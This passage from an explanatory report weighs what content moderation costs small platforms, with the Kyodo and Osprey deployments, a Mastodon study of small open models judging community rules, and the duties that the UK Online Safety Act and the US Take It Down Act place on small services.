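The platform's software can keep up with a flood of abuse. CoPE-B-S1 would check the extra posts for 60 cents, less than it cost to write them. Using GPT-5.4 as the stronger second model to review the 70,000 extra flags would cost about $105 a day. An open model such as gpt-oss-120b would do this for little more than a dollar a day, plus the cost of its reasoning. A flood of abuse is therefore one situation in which a cheap open second model would save a small platform money.

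Human reviewers would have a harder time keeping up. With $3.20 worth of text, the abuser could cause enough extra flags to take 369 hours a day to review, which would cost about $5,500 at $15 an hour.

Banning each account after its first confirmed violation would cut this work. If the abuser used 10,000 accounts that posted ten times each, the team would need only 10,000 extra reviews, or 56 hours of work. At the earlier made-up price of 5 cents per account, those accounts would cost the abuser $500, far more than the text. Since 98% of the flags are now correct, the app could also remove flagged posts from new accounts automatically for a few days, though it would remove some legitimate posts by mistake.

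### What platforms have adopted

Kyodo, a messaging app for communities, shows what a small team can run. Its users have sent more than 700 million messages in two years, or almost a million a day, about the same as the app in the example. ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026) says that Kyodo pays $260 a month to run Coop, ROOST's review software, for six reviewers, and that this is 60% less than the alternatives. The money pays for rented servers rather than a licence, and it doesn't cover the reviewers' time.

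Kyodo's old system could group reports only by user, and its backlog kept growing. With Coop, the team reviewed about 5,600 cases in one week. At 20 seconds each, that would take 31 hours, which six people could manage part-time, although serious cases take much longer. The team averaged about 800 cases a day, compared with 58,500 flags in the example, so Kyodo evidently doesn't send people every message that a check finds slightly suspicious.

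Coop may have helped Kyodo most in reporting child abuse. Kyodo's staff previously filed every report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children by hand. With Coop's built-in connection, they filed 19 reports in under two weeks. Kyodo's chief executive praised the software in an account published by ROOST, which makes it. ROOST says the threats in those 19 reports would otherwise have gone undetected, but it doesn't say how many reports Kyodo filed in the weeks before.

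Kyodo checks messages automatically with OpenAI's closed Moderation API, so its case shows little about open-weight models, though it does show that a small team can benefit from open-source software. ROOST also writes that all of Kyodo's safety data stays within Kyodo's systems, but ROOST's own diagram shows Coop checking content with OpenAI's service. Replacing that service with a self-hosted open-weight model would make the statement true. Kyodo might still reasonably prefer the free service, since Kyodo's $260 setup apparently includes no graphics card.

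Installing Coop also took some skill. Kyodo runs it on several servers, and the documentation was incomplete when the team started. Volunteers from ROOST's community helped find errors and reduce storage use, and fixed one problem within two days. A forum whose only administrator has never managed a database would have a harder time installing it.

Osprey, the rules engine that Discord built and gave to ROOST, has the largest published numbers. ROOST said at the open-source conference FOSDEM that Bluesky runs more than 45 million events a day through it. The first set of automated rules triggered over 100,000 enforcement actions a day. But people write Osprey's rules, so this is another success for open-source software rather than for open-weight models.

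Kyodo, Bluesky and DoorDash have published results, but none has attributed its results to an open-weight model that judges text. A platform could fill this important gap by running such a model and comparing user reports, appeals and review time before and after.

The closest evidence for volunteer-run servers is a study by La Cava and Tagarelli that Chou and colleagues describe. The researchers collected the rules of 508 servers on Mastodon, a social network made up of independently run servers, along with 100 posts from each. They had six small open-weight models judge whether the posts followed the rules, explain their verdicts and suggest improvements, and they reported good results. This is evidence that small open models can work with many different communities' rules. But the researchers ran the models themselves, so the study doesn't show whether volunteers would have the time to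 install one or would trust its verdicts.

### What the law requires of small services

The UK's Online Safety Act, which applies to services with users in the UK, adds to small platforms' work. Ofcom, the regulator, estimates that it covers more than 100,000 services, from large social networks to small community forums. Some small services told Ofcom that they might have to close. Ofcom replied that this was unlikely to be necessary and that the heaviest duties fall on large or high-risk services.

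Every service must assess the risk of illegal content. If it has good reason to judge the risk low, Ofcom expects it to have these basic measures:

- terms and conditions that people can easily find and understand
- a way for users to complain about illegal or harmful posts, and a process for dealing with complaints
- the ability to review posts and quickly take down illegal ones
- a named person who is responsible for compliance

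Ofcom's codes list 14 basic measures in all. The law firm Bristows thinks they may not be too onerous for a very small forum where people already review everything. None of the four measures above requires automatic text moderation, so a low-risk forum doesn't need a language model, open or closed, to meet them. A model could help by sorting complaints so that a volunteer sees the urgent ones first, but people would still have to do the paperwork and make the decisions.

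*UK Online Safety Act 2023*, the law firm Reed Smith's running log of changes to the rules, describes a survey of 125 services that Ofcom published in September 2026. Of these services, 94% had some process for moderating content, but only 67% had completed an assessment of illegal content. Ofcom cautions that the sample isn't representative and that the services reported on themselves.

The rules also keep changing. Since September 30, 2026, Ofcom has expected certain higher-risk services to use hash matching, which compares an uploaded image's digital fingerprint with those of known intimate images shared without consent. From November 2, some services need a written plan for crises in which illegal or harmful posts surge. Ofcom will also consult on a duty to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours. A volunteer has to work out which of these apply, because a text model can't do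 so reliably.

Small services can still be penalised if they carry serious risks. Ofcom fined the provider of a suicide discussion forum £950,000, according to *Ofcom escalates Online Safety Act enforcement* (Antoniou, 2026). The forum had been cited in connection with more than 130 deaths in the UK. Ofcom says it will be reasonable with small, low-risk services that try to comply, and will usually give them a chance to fix a problem before it takes formal action.

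The US Take It Down Act is narrower but stricter about time. It covers intimate photos and videos shared without the subject's consent, including ones made with AI. Platforms had until May 19, 2026 to set up a removal process. After a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to remove the image and any identical copies it knows of. The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this part of the law and can seek up to $53,088 per violation.

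The duty depends on what a service does, regardless of its size. National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) says the Act may cover any website or app that mainly provides a forum for user content. A hobby forum that allows image uploads could therefore have the same 48-hour deadline as Facebook. In its guidance for businesses, the FTC says people without an account must also be able to file a request, and platforms should give each request a tracking number.

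The FTC says it sent its first warning letters to 12 services that make fake nude images from ordinary photos, not to small forums. But a forum with one administrator could miss the deadline over a long weekend. It needs a second person who can remove images, and perhaps a rule that hides a reported image until someone reviews it.

Open-weight language models help little with these duties, because the material is mostly images. A small platform can detect known images with hash matching, which needs no language model. The FTC suggests that platforms share hashes of removed images with StopNCII.org, or with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children if the person shown is a minor, so that other platforms can block the same files. A forum that can't do any of this could switch off image uploads at no cost, though its members may value them.
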